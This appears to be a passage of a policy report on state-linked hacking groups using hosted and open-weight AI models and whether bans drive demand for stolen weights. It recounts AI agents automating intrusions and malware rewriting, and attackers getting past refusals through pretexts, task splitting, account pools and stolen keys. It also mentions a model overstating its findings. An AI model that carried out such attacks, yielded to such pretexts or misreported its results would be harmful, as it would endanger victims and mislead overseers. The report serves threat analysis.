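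- It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
- It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed details of an unannounced product.
- It broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies.
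- It compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which let it direct malware at guests of interest, particularly people connected with Ukraine.

There is some outside support for the last of these, because Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel method in July 2026.

The group probably relied on Claude most for automatically rebuilding malware. Spies used to lose time rewriting a program whenever a security company learned to recognise it. GTG-20006's AI agents did the rewriting and placed each undetected version on temporary servers, ready for use. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Losing access to Claude would hurt a group with that advantage more than a team that occasionally uses it to fix a script.

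### GTG-10007: students, unknown flaws and a weak link to the state

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

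The link to the Chinese state is weak. The group scouted foreign governments and collected military doctrine, defence reporting and policy papers, which the company says matched state intelligence priorities. But it does not name an agency that employed or paid the operators, and their contacts with security companies could have been ordinary job-hunting by students. The group's automated workflows targeted organisations around the world, but it kept its hands-on intrusion work to victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence unit. The operators may have been freelancers or aspiring contractors who hoped to sell what they found. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) presents the case as two undergraduates running an "exploit foundry", not as a government campaign.

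Their use of Claude was still ambitious. The central project was a search for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a product's manufacturer does not yet know about. Claude examined the software inside security and network devices, suggested where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the operators' laboratory. When an attempt failed, it revised the code and tried again. The group confirmed several zero-days in its main target, a major security product. The research also produced working exploits for several kinds of network and security appliance. One workflow aimed at network appliances found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

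The monthly figure may include false claims, because Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002. The laboratory tests should have weeded out many of them, but Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen passed.

Other agents worked in parallel. A lead agent divided reconnaissance jobs among many subordinate agents, and thirteen more agents ran on a schedule to download material from websites, including public American military and government sites. The group saved its target lists, passwords and instructions so that each new session could continue where the last had stopped. People spent most of their time developing the system, reading its output and handling intrusions.

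The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also gained enough access to a retailer's live systems to show that it could alter them. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

### Frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later groups could download one. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked actor had used two public frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a well-known East Asian security platform and a Japanese technology company. Hexstrike connects models to more than 150 security tools, according to iTnews. The actor combined Hexstrike with a memory system that kept an up-to-date map of the target's exposed systems, so the agent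 could choose the next reconnaissance tool on its own. Strix used several agents to look for vulnerabilities and verify them.

Google did not name the model behind the frameworks or report a successful break-in. Its analysts inferred from the combination of tools that the actor was moving towards searches that need little human oversight. The case is therefore evidence of interest in automated attacks, but it provides little information about how well they work.

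A campaign discovered in June 2026 achieved more. thenote.app's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that Chinese operators breached government systems and targeted financial firms, and that the security firm Hunt.io found the campaign while investigating known attack servers. Deepwatch, another security company, describes what appears to be the same campaign and suspects that the Chinese state sponsored it. DeepSeek analysed the targets and rewrote failed exploits, while Claude Code ran commands on compromised machines and kept the operators' sessions alive. The operators split the work this way to avoid sending Claude requests it was likely to refuse.

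In October 2026 investigators linked two Chinese groups to the same public framework, ARTEX. Security testers can use it to simulate a complete attack, from reconnaissance to data theft. It works with any model, according to Microsoft, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026).

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a campaign by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group had gained control of applications belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service companies, and tried to use them to enter the cloud systems of ConnectWise's customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports attempts against more than 2,250 customer environments. AI agents handled much of the scanning, password guessing and misuse of the applications' credentials.

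In several cases, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours, according to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026), but most of its attempts failed. A separate burst of password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The successful attacks relied on trust that ConnectWise's customers had already placed in its applications, and the agents contributed mainly by exploiting that trust quickly.

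The best outside view of how operators and agents work together comes from a campaign by the other group, Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group's use of ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that the server controlling the agents sometimes exposed its contents to the internet, and that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it. This evidence doesn't depend on a model provider's account of its own customers.

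The transcripts show a person steering the agents in Chinese at important points. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied an old export from the organisation's mail server, and the agent used keys in it to read mailboxes, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The operator also supplied a key from an earlier leak that helped the agent reach the internal network. The agent did the technical work, but it depended on stolen material that the group already had.

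The pace was much faster than a person could manage. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers working by hand typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The planning agents in one intrusion processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. That would cost $980, a small sum for a state, at the $0.70 per million tokens that Mistral charges for input to its Large 4 model.

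Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them. It told reporters that about 140 were compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence. The nine confirmed cases include the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, where the group got deep into the networks.

### The cases compared

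The results in the table are those that investigators reported, and the shares of work refer to the model's part in the attack.

| Case | Attribution and confidence | Targets | Share of work by the model | Confirmed results | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Chinese state-sponsored; "suspected" in a later report | About 30 organisations | 80–90% of tactical work, as estimated by the provider | A handful of intrusions | Account bans over ten days |
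| GTG-20006 (2026) | Russian state espionage; consistent with reporting on Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations | Part of every stage; no percentage | Email from at least eight organisations, drone software, identity records | Disruption by the provider |
| GTG-10007 (2026) | Chinese-speaking operators; weak link to the state | About 50 organisations | Much of the research, collection and reconnaissance; no percentage | Three data thefts or intrusions; several new flaws confirmed in a laboratory | Account bans |
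| Hexstrike and Strix user (2026) | Suspected link to China | A Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform | Reconnaissance and vulnerability checks; no percentage | None reported | Not reported |
| Claude Code and DeepSeek campaign (2026) | Suspected Chinese state sponsorship | Government systems and financial firms | Analysis, exploit repair and commands; no percentage | Breaches of government systems | Not reported |
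| Storm-0940 (2026) | Aligned with the Chinese state, in Microsoft's assessment | Hundreds of organisations | Much of the scanning and login attempts; no percentage | Privileged cloud access at several organisations | Still trying new targets when reported |
| Vapor Panda (2026) | Linked to China, in CrowdStrike's assessment | More than 200 organisations | Most commands, with a person steering; no percentage | Activity inside nine organisations; about 140 on a looser count | Still active when reported |

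GTG-1002 is the only case with a published percentage for the model's share of the work, so the cases can't show whether that share has grown. They do show that the method has spread. Providers and security companies choose which cases to publish, but several companies with different sources of evidence have now described the same arrangement, in which people set the goals and agents do most of the hands-on work.

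Attacks do not seem to succeed more when the model has more autonomy. GTG-20006 kept people in charge of targeting and still stole a great deal, while Storm-0940's most automated activity, the password guessing, achieved nothing. Help Net Security reports that Chinese-speaking attackers, whom Kaspersky has not linked to any known group, broke in by hand and only later installed an agent. The agent's last burst of work, which included copying a database, took less than an hour. In another campaign, a Chinese-speaking hacker set up DeepSeek as an autonomous attacker, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, found that the confirmed results came from manual work.

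### Does dependence on a model create demand for its weights?

These cases suggest an argument which the earlier requests for scripts and translations could not support. The more a unit's operations depend on a model, the more the unit should be willing to pay for a copy that no provider can withdraw.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a model does a certain share of the work and people do the rest, then:

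work completed per unit of human effort = 1 ÷ (1 − model's share)

If a model does 80 per cent of the work, each operator can get through five times as much as before, and at 90 per cent ten times as much. If GTG-1002 really worked at 90 per cent and then lost all access to AI, the same staff could do only a tenth as much. This somewhat exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that people would repeat everything the model did, including following false leads. But even a much smaller loss would hurt an agency that has more targets than its staff can handle.

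However, the unit would rarely have to return to working entirely by hand. If a substitute model could do 75 per cent of the work, each operator would complete four times as much as without AI, so output would fall from ten to four, not to one. The stolen weights would be worth only the difference between ten and four, minus the trouble of getting them. If the substitute could do 88 per cent, output would still be above eight, and there would be little reason to attempt a difficult theft.

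The published campaigns suggest that substitutes for stolen weights work fairly well. Vapor Panda relied mostly on DeepSeek, an open-weight model, although the group may have used DeepSeek's hosted service. None of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its most restricted models, so GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 got their results with generally available models.

Much of what made the campaigns effective also sits outside the model. GTG-1002's framework tracked the progress of each attack, and GTG-10007 kept its target lists and instructions in its own files. A ban doesn't delete any of this. The operators would have to adjust their instructions to a new model and might find it less reliable, but they would not have to start again. Switching is easier still with ARTEX, whose documentation suggests that it can connect to models from several providers, according to iTnews. Its developer withdrew the code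 in October 2026 because of the misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate.

Criminals have reached similar levels of automation with the same kinds of tools. CyberScoop describes a theft by affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group in which AI agents did nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 cloud access tokens in about 34 hours. Heavy reliance on a model therefore doesn't show that a state has unusual needs.

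The argument from dependence is stronger for groups that never had skilled staff. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes a November 2026 FBI warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. Without their models, such people could hardly continue, but they are also the least likely to be able to break into a well-defended AI company. A more capable agency in the same government could steal the weights for them, though it would first have to decide that their work was worth one of its own operations.

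Skilled espionage units may choose to rely less on agents. Google's analysts find that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect, according to Help Net Security. An intelligence service that hopes to stay inside a ministry's network for years might use agents for research and analysis and leave the intrusion to people. The analysts also mention a Chinese group that was building its own attack framework, probably for espionage, which suggests that at least one group would rather improve the software around the model than use public frameworks.

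GTG-1002's operators would also have benefited from a model that made fewer false claims of success. Stealing Claude would not have directly given them one, because the stolen copy would have made the same mistakes until someone retrained it.

Relying on a hosted model seems riskiest for vulnerability research. A zero-day is valuable because the manufacturer does not know about it, and GTG-10007 searched for zero-days using a hosted model, where Anthropic could see the work. A provider that discovers such a programme can warn the manufacturers, whose updates could make months of research useless. A state running its own search would therefore have good reason to move it to a self-hosted model. It would have reason to steal a closed model for this only if the open-weight models it could download found noticeably fewer flaws.

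## How well do these reports measure what states want?

A state that moved its vulnerability research to its own servers would no longer appear in the providers' reports. The units that most value secrecy have the strongest reason to avoid hosted models, so the reports are limited evidence of demand for weights.

### What a provider can see

A provider sees a customer's requests, the model's answers, any uploaded files, and the details the customer gives when registering and paying. When the model works as an agent, the provider also sees the result of each command, so Anthropic could see some of what GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 did inside their victims' networks.

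AI companies can directly observe only what happens on their own platforms. Anthropic writes that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting to learn what happened. Companies similarly lose sight of hacking when an operator copies code from a chat window and uses it elsewhere.

Some groups also spread their work over several services. OpenAI notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. In CNews's *Гибридный заход* (2026), the Russian security firm F6 describes a group called TAT26-12 that had an OpenAI model analyse the internal servers of organisations in Mexico. The group then passed the results to Claude, which helped the group exploit vulnerabilities. Each provider would have seen only part of the attack in its logs.

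UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group, ran an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into, so no AI provider could see its requests. According to Gizmodo, Google found that this gave the group free computing power and left less of a trail than a commercial model would. A company that monitors only its own customers would miss such cases, but Google's analysts have a better chance than most of noticing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 tracker drew on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on Gemini.

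Some users of hosted models hide well. Anthropic points out that a stolen API key gives an attacker cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's real owner. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Anthropic eventually caught this person, but a patient intelligence service might hide better.

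A unit appears in a report only if it uses the provider's model and the provider notices it, links it to a state and publishes the case. Multiplying the chances of these four steps shows how much the reports could over-represent careless units. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Careless unit | Careful unit |
|---|---|---|
| Uses this provider's model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Provider notices the misuse | 0.5 | 0.1 |
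| Provider links it to a state | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Provider publishes the case | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Appears in a report | 0.10 | 0.005 |

With these numbers, a careless unit is 20 times as likely to appear as a careful one. Units able to steal weights from a well-guarded developer are probably closer to the right-hand column. Evidence from outside the providers has a similar bias, since investigators learned about Vapor Panda's agents from a server the group left exposed. The record does include skilled groups, though. If GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, one of Russia's most capable espionage groups used Claude at every stage of its work and got caught.

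### Notable cases and uncertain attributions

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Such cases can prove that something happens but not how often. A reader who treated GTG-20006 as an average espionage unit would probably overestimate how much such units depend on AI, and therefore how much they might want a copy of the weights. But a unit that wanted the weights would probably be among the heaviest and most ambitious users, so the unusual cases are worth studying for this question.

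Attribution has become harder, partly because of AI. Investigators used to treat a complex, well-run operation as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic finds that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because with AI, criminals and lone activists can run operations that once took a skilled team. That leaves clues such as language, choice of targets and shared infrastructure, which are often ambiguous. F6, for example, counts PhantomCore among nine pro-state groups that used AI against Russian organisations in 2026, but also describes it as a criminal group that since 2024 has been moving towards encrypting its victims' systems for money.

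A wrong attribution makes a report much less useful for measuring what a state wants. If the students in GTG-10007 were freelancers, we can infer little from their search for zero-days about what the Chinese government would pay for. Even a correct attribution usually identifies only the unit that did the hacking, but a ministry that never appears in a provider's logs might decide whether to steal a model.

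The best answer to these doubts is a matching report from someone with separate evidence. Microsoft's account of the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi supports Anthropic's account of GTG-20006. The research project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that began its review of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and independently confirmed who was involved. Many apparent confirmations are weaker. For example, the CNews article repeats Anthropic's disputed estimate of how much of GTG-1002's work Claude did, which adds no evidence.

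### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers far more users than the company's case reports do. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts than this over the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify.

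They summarized each account's activity and extracted the attack methods from the summary. They then matched the methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network, and the techniques used to carry them out. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because the parts are added, not multiplied, an account can score highly even if the researchers know of no victim.

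The best-known result in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is that 560 of the 832 accounts, or 67.3 per cent, used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. The researchers coded these accounts under malware development, and their examples range from code that hides inside another program to scripts for managing accounts automatically. The figure measures accounts, not requests, and does not show how many of the programs worked or reached a victim. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

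None of these percentages is for state hackers alone. Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts and do not say how many belonged to state-linked groups. Most attackers are criminals, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, attributes close to 15 per cent of breaches by outsiders to state-affiliated groups. If the same share applied to the banned accounts, about 125 would be state-linked and 707 would not. The 560 accounts that developed malware could then include all of the state-linked accounts or none.

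The study is even less representative of states because it included only accounts that attracted attention and left a detailed record. A group that gave each account a single small task, as the Korean-language operators in OpenAI's October 2025 report seemed to do, might leave too little in any one account to classify. If it did leave enough, the study could count it as several actors.

The espionage cases are also far from the average. Verizon used an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts, and reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1 per cent of them (at most seven) as high or critical risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, so we can infer little about such a group from the median account, which used AI for 16 techniques.

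### More misuse or better detection?

Guru and colleagues rated 33.5 per cent of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in what the classifiers detect could affect both which accounts enter the study and how they score.

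The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 in the first half to almost 1.3 in the second, an increase of about two and a half times. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. A company that concentrates on its most dangerous users could perhaps manage that, but it would be a large improvement in six months. Better detection probably explains some of the rise, but the data can't show how much.

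Security companies with no AI model of their own to monitor offer a partial check. BNT's *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes cases the security company ESET recorded between April and September 2026 in which established hacking groups used AI, mainly to speed up laborious jobs such as writing malware and building decoy websites. F6 saw only two cases in Russia in 2025, one in October and one in November, but counted nine groups in 2026.

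F6 found some of its evidence in the attackers' own materials and did not depend on an American provider's logs. One script had comments in a format typical of AI, and a server belonging to PhantomCore showed traces of CyberStrikeAI, a public framework for automated security testing. F6 may also have been looking harder by then, but its findings and ESET's together make it likely that attackers' use of AI really is growing. They are much weaker evidence of demand for weights, because comments in a script, like those in CANFAIL, don't identify the model.

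### Results and motives

How much a state would pay for a model should depend on what the model helps it achieve, but providers often can't tell what that is. Verizon compared Anthropic's data with its own record of breaches. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of breaches stayed at 16 per cent. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The matter isn't settled, because their breach data end in October 2025 and Microsoft's incident responders saw phishing's share rise steeply over a later period.

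Verizon also checked how unusual the requested techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each one. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most of these users therefore wanted help with things that existing tools already did, which gives them little reason to steal a frontier model. The few state groups in the data could be an exception, but Verizon's figures don't separate them from other users.

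The providers have an interest in what they report. A dramatic case advertises a company's ability to catch spies and can support the policies it favours. Anthropic has also confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public, so its reputation has direct financial value. But these reports also show that its product helped Russian spies steal email and identity records, which reflects badly on the company. Other organisations with different interests have reported similar activity. According to Help Net Security, the FBI, which does not sell AI models, warned in November that attackers had been using the ARTEX framework since at least August against targets in government, defence, finance and other sectors.

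Commercial interest could lead providers to underreport attempted theft. A provider can present banning a spy as a success, but reporting an attempt to steal its weights means admitting that someone got close to its most valuable property, so it might tell only the authorities. Public reports may therefore make misuse of hosted models look more common than attempts to steal them, even if both happen.

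### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show how much the public record should change anyone's mind. Suppose the question is whether a particular state has a programme to acquire the weights of closed models. Then:

revised probability = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability that the programme exists, before seeing the evidence, a is the chance of seeing that evidence if the programme exists, and b is the chance of seeing it if it doesn't. All the values below are illustrative.

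Suppose we put the probability that a state wants stolen weights at 30 per cent before considering reports that providers have caught its hackers using hosted models. Such reports are likely whether or not the state wants weights, because hackers want help with code and translation in either case. If the probability of the reports is 90 per cent when the state wants weights and 80 per cent when it doesn't, the revised probability is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 33 per cent. Together, the reports raise the estimate by only about three percentage points.

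The same method applies to the absence of reported thefts. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not observed direct attacks by established state-linked groups on frontier models or generative AI products. A programme might go unreported because it is still being planned or because a victim keeps quiet. Suppose the chance of no report is 0.7 if a programme exists and 0.98 if none does. The probability that a programme exists then falls from 30 per cent to 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.686), or about 23 per cent.

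The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The last column assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the programme exists.

| Starting probability | After reports of hosted use | After silence about theft | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| 30% | 33% | 23% | 26% |
| 60% | 63% | 52% | 55% |

The starting probability affects the conclusion far more than either piece of evidence does. Someone who initially thought a programme unlikely would still think so after seeing the evidence, and someone who started at 60 per cent would still think it slightly more likely than not.

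Hosted use is weak evidence of a programme because b, the probability that a state without one uses hosted models, is so high. Even if every state with a programme used hosted models, so that a was 1, the probability of a programme would rise only to 35 per cent. If a state that wanted weights told its best units to stay off foreign servers, a might be 0.6, and reports of hosted use would lower the probability to 24 per cent.

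More reports of the same kind don't help much either, because once we know that a country's hackers use hosted models, we would expect further examples whether or not the country has a programme. Treating a dozen reports about one country as independent would wrongly raise the estimate from 30 to 64 per cent.

The effect of silence depends mostly on how likely the public would be to hear of a real programme. If skilled thieves and discreet victims make the chance of silence despite a programme 0.95, the probability that a programme exists falls only from 30 to 29 per cent. If that chance is 0.3, the probability falls to 12 per cent. The bias towards careless units and the providers' reasons for keeping quiet both suggest the chance is closer to 0.95, so silence is probably weaker evidence than the main example suggests. The silence was also less complete by September, when Google reported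 that attackers were targeting proprietary AI assets (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

### What better evidence would look like

Evidence is useful if it would be much more likely when a state has a programme to steal weights than when it does not. Suppose investigators found that a state's hackers had broken into a developer and targeted the systems that store its weights. If, again as an illustration, the chance of such a discovery were 0.2 with a programme and 0.01 without one, a single case would raise the probability of a programme from 30 to 90 per cent. If there were only an even chance that the state was responsible for the break-in, the probability would rise to about 58 per cent.

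Several kinds of observation could have this sort of effect:

| Observation | Why it would suggest demand for weights | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders at a developer look for the systems that store or run its weights | They pass over easier material, such as email, to reach the model | They want research code or customer data kept on the same systems |
| An intelligence service recruits or bribes staff who have access to weights | Recruiting an insider takes time and puts an agent at risk | The service wants research ideas or business plans |
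| A contract or tasking document asks for a closed model's weights | It records what the state wants and perhaps what it will pay | The document is forged, or a contractor is promoting its own idea |
| A unit prepares hardware and software to fit one particular closed model | Few buyers would do this without expecting to get the weights | The unit plans to run an open-weight model of similar design |
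| Investigators find a closed model running on a state's own servers | Someone has obtained a copy | The model is an imitation trained on the original's answers |

A developer's security staff, counterintelligence services or prosecutors would be the first to see most of these signs. A team that monitors customers' requests would rarely see them.

Some public evidence comes close to showing that states want model weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports Google's finding that Chinese actors have targeted proprietary AI research and models, both at AI companies and at organisations that use AI. This is stronger evidence of demand for weights than any report of hosted use, but "research and models" covers much more than weights. The same article says that TA419, a China-aligned group, targeted AI policy specialists at American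 think tanks, universities and law firms with phishing. This shows an interest in AI development, but such specialists do not normally have a frontier model's weights.

Providers can occasionally tell from their own logs that someone wants more than the models on sale. Anthropic found that the stated goal of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, was access to a Claude model that the company had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. This is much clearer evidence of demand than a request to fix a script. But the group wanted access, which a working account would have given it without the weights.

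## What do state-linked actors do when a provider bans or refuses them?

A banned user can usually get another working account. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it could connect to a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and it helped partners take down the networks that carried the traffic, but the operator was back within days. The platform served scientists at civilian and military institutions, not hackers, but Anthropic's description of the case is unusually clear about what happens after a ban.

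People who carry on after a ban or refusal have to give up time, money or secrecy, so their behaviour is better evidence of demand than ordinary use is. They can reword the request, open more accounts, use someone else's account, or turn to another model, roughly in increasing order of sacrifice.

### Asking again

Rewording a refused request takes almost no effort. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how a China-linked group asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the group had already compromised. When Gemini refused, the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful help. It reused the pretext for later requests about phishing and exploits. The Iranian group MuddyWater got past refusals by posing as a student.

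Others divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian user whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less well when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic does not say whether this person worked for the state.

State-linked actors don't get past every refusal. One contractor used Claude to try to recruit informants with access to Uyghur military units in Syria. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the contractor was working for Chinese state security. Claude helped with much of this effort but declined to help with covert interrogation or with fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not report whether the contractor got that help elsewhere.

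Each further attempt also gives the provider more information about the actor. While developing its own malware, MuddyWater gave Gemini a script containing the address of its command server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign. Google would not have received the script if the group had hosted its own model, even one it could download for free.

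### More accounts

An actor can get around account bans by registering many accounts. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, a China-linked group, had tried to use a publicly available program that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The program supposedly also gets past the checks meant to block automated sign-ups. Google does not say whether it worked for UNC6201, but it does say that attackers exploit free trials this way to subsidise their operations.

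A second China-linked group, UNC5673, uses relay software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. The software sends requests from many users through the pooled accounts, which makes it harder for a provider to see a pattern in any one user's traffic. If the provider bans one account, the rest keep working. UNC5673 has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, and it overlaps with Temp.HEX, the group that used Gemini to research people in Pakistan.

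The effort needed to keep a pool going depends on its size and on how long each account survives:

new accounts needed per day = accounts in the pool ÷ average life of an account in days

Bans force an actor to keep replacing accounts, and the faster the provider detects them, the more the actor has to replace. Maintaining a pool of 20 accounts that each last ten days would take two new ones a day, which would be tedious to register by hand but easy to automate. If the provider banned accounts after two days on average, the pool would need ten new ones a day.

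According to Google, pooling also lets users share costs. UNC5673 may have wanted the disguise more than the savings, but a group that splits the price of a subscription doesn't seem to have an unlimited budget.

The virology platform recovered in a similar way. Within weeks of the ban, its operator was developing it from consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-data-retention arrangements, under which the content of requests is not stored. In a separate case, Anthropic found one account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

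Anthropic now tries to trace a pool of accounts to the organisation behind it and ban the whole pool. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from countries where it does not offer its service, such as China, Russia and Iran. This should stop many resellers but may do less against an intelligence service, which can probably produce convincing fake identity documents.

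### Stolen access

An attacker can also use an account that belongs to a real customer. Companies often accidentally leave API keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, and criminals search for them constantly. Criminals also steal login tokens by infecting users' computers. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers sell this access to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until it runs out and then move to the next.

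According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen API key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and use the owner as cover. The cover would matter most to a spy agency, although the requests themselves could still reveal its targets, as they could with a relay.

Most of the known cases are criminal:

| Group | Type | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminal | Moved their attacks onto AI keys stolen from victims |
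| GTG-50020 | Criminal | Took several providers' keys from an AI vendor's testing system and used them for further attacks |
| GTG-50021 | Criminal | Sold cheap "Claude" access that really led to another model, and stole its customers' logins |
| TeamPCP | Criminal | Compromised LiteLLM, a program that connects software to several AI providers |
| GTG-50029 | Hacktivist | Ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys |
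| APT28 | Russian state | Probably used stolen tokens to query an open-weight model |

The LiteLLM attack, which TeamPCP claimed in March 2026, may have added many keys to the market. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that the attack could have exposed a considerable number of AI credentials because so many companies use LiteLLM. A state could buy such keys through a broker without stealing anything itself, but it would run the same risk as GTG-50021's customers of paying for one model and getting another.

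### PROMPTSTEAL and its borrowed model

In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28, and other groups. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28 using new malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

PROMPTSTEAL is malware disguised as an image-generation program. While the victim uses the program, it sends fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returns Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents from common folders. The malware runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

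Ukrainian investigators found the same program independently. CERT-UA, the country's computer emergency response team, named it LAMEHUG in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025). The attackers posed as a ministry official and sent it to government bodies from a compromised email account, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the agency that oversees CERT-UA. CERT-UA connects the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence. Its analysts also identified the model as Qwen, The Hacker News (2025) reported, so the two investigations reached the same conclusions about the malware, the model and the likely culprit.

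APT28's malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts open models, using access tokens that Google thinks were probably stolen. APT28 could have run the model itself, because at two bytes for each of its 32 billion parameters, the weights take up 64 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single H200 chip. It may have preferred Hugging Face because a connection to a popular website attracts less attention than one to an unknown server. However, Hugging Face could cut off the malware's access to the model by cancelling the tokens.

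The task was also so easy that an experienced programmer could have written the commands into the malware in a few minutes. Nothing published shows that APT28 turned to Qwen because OpenAI had banned it, but the case shows that a leading Russian espionage group was willing to use a modest open-weight model when the task was simple enough.

### How far open-weight models lag

For harder jobs, an open-weight model's value depends on how far it lags behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap on Epoch's general index of ability was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

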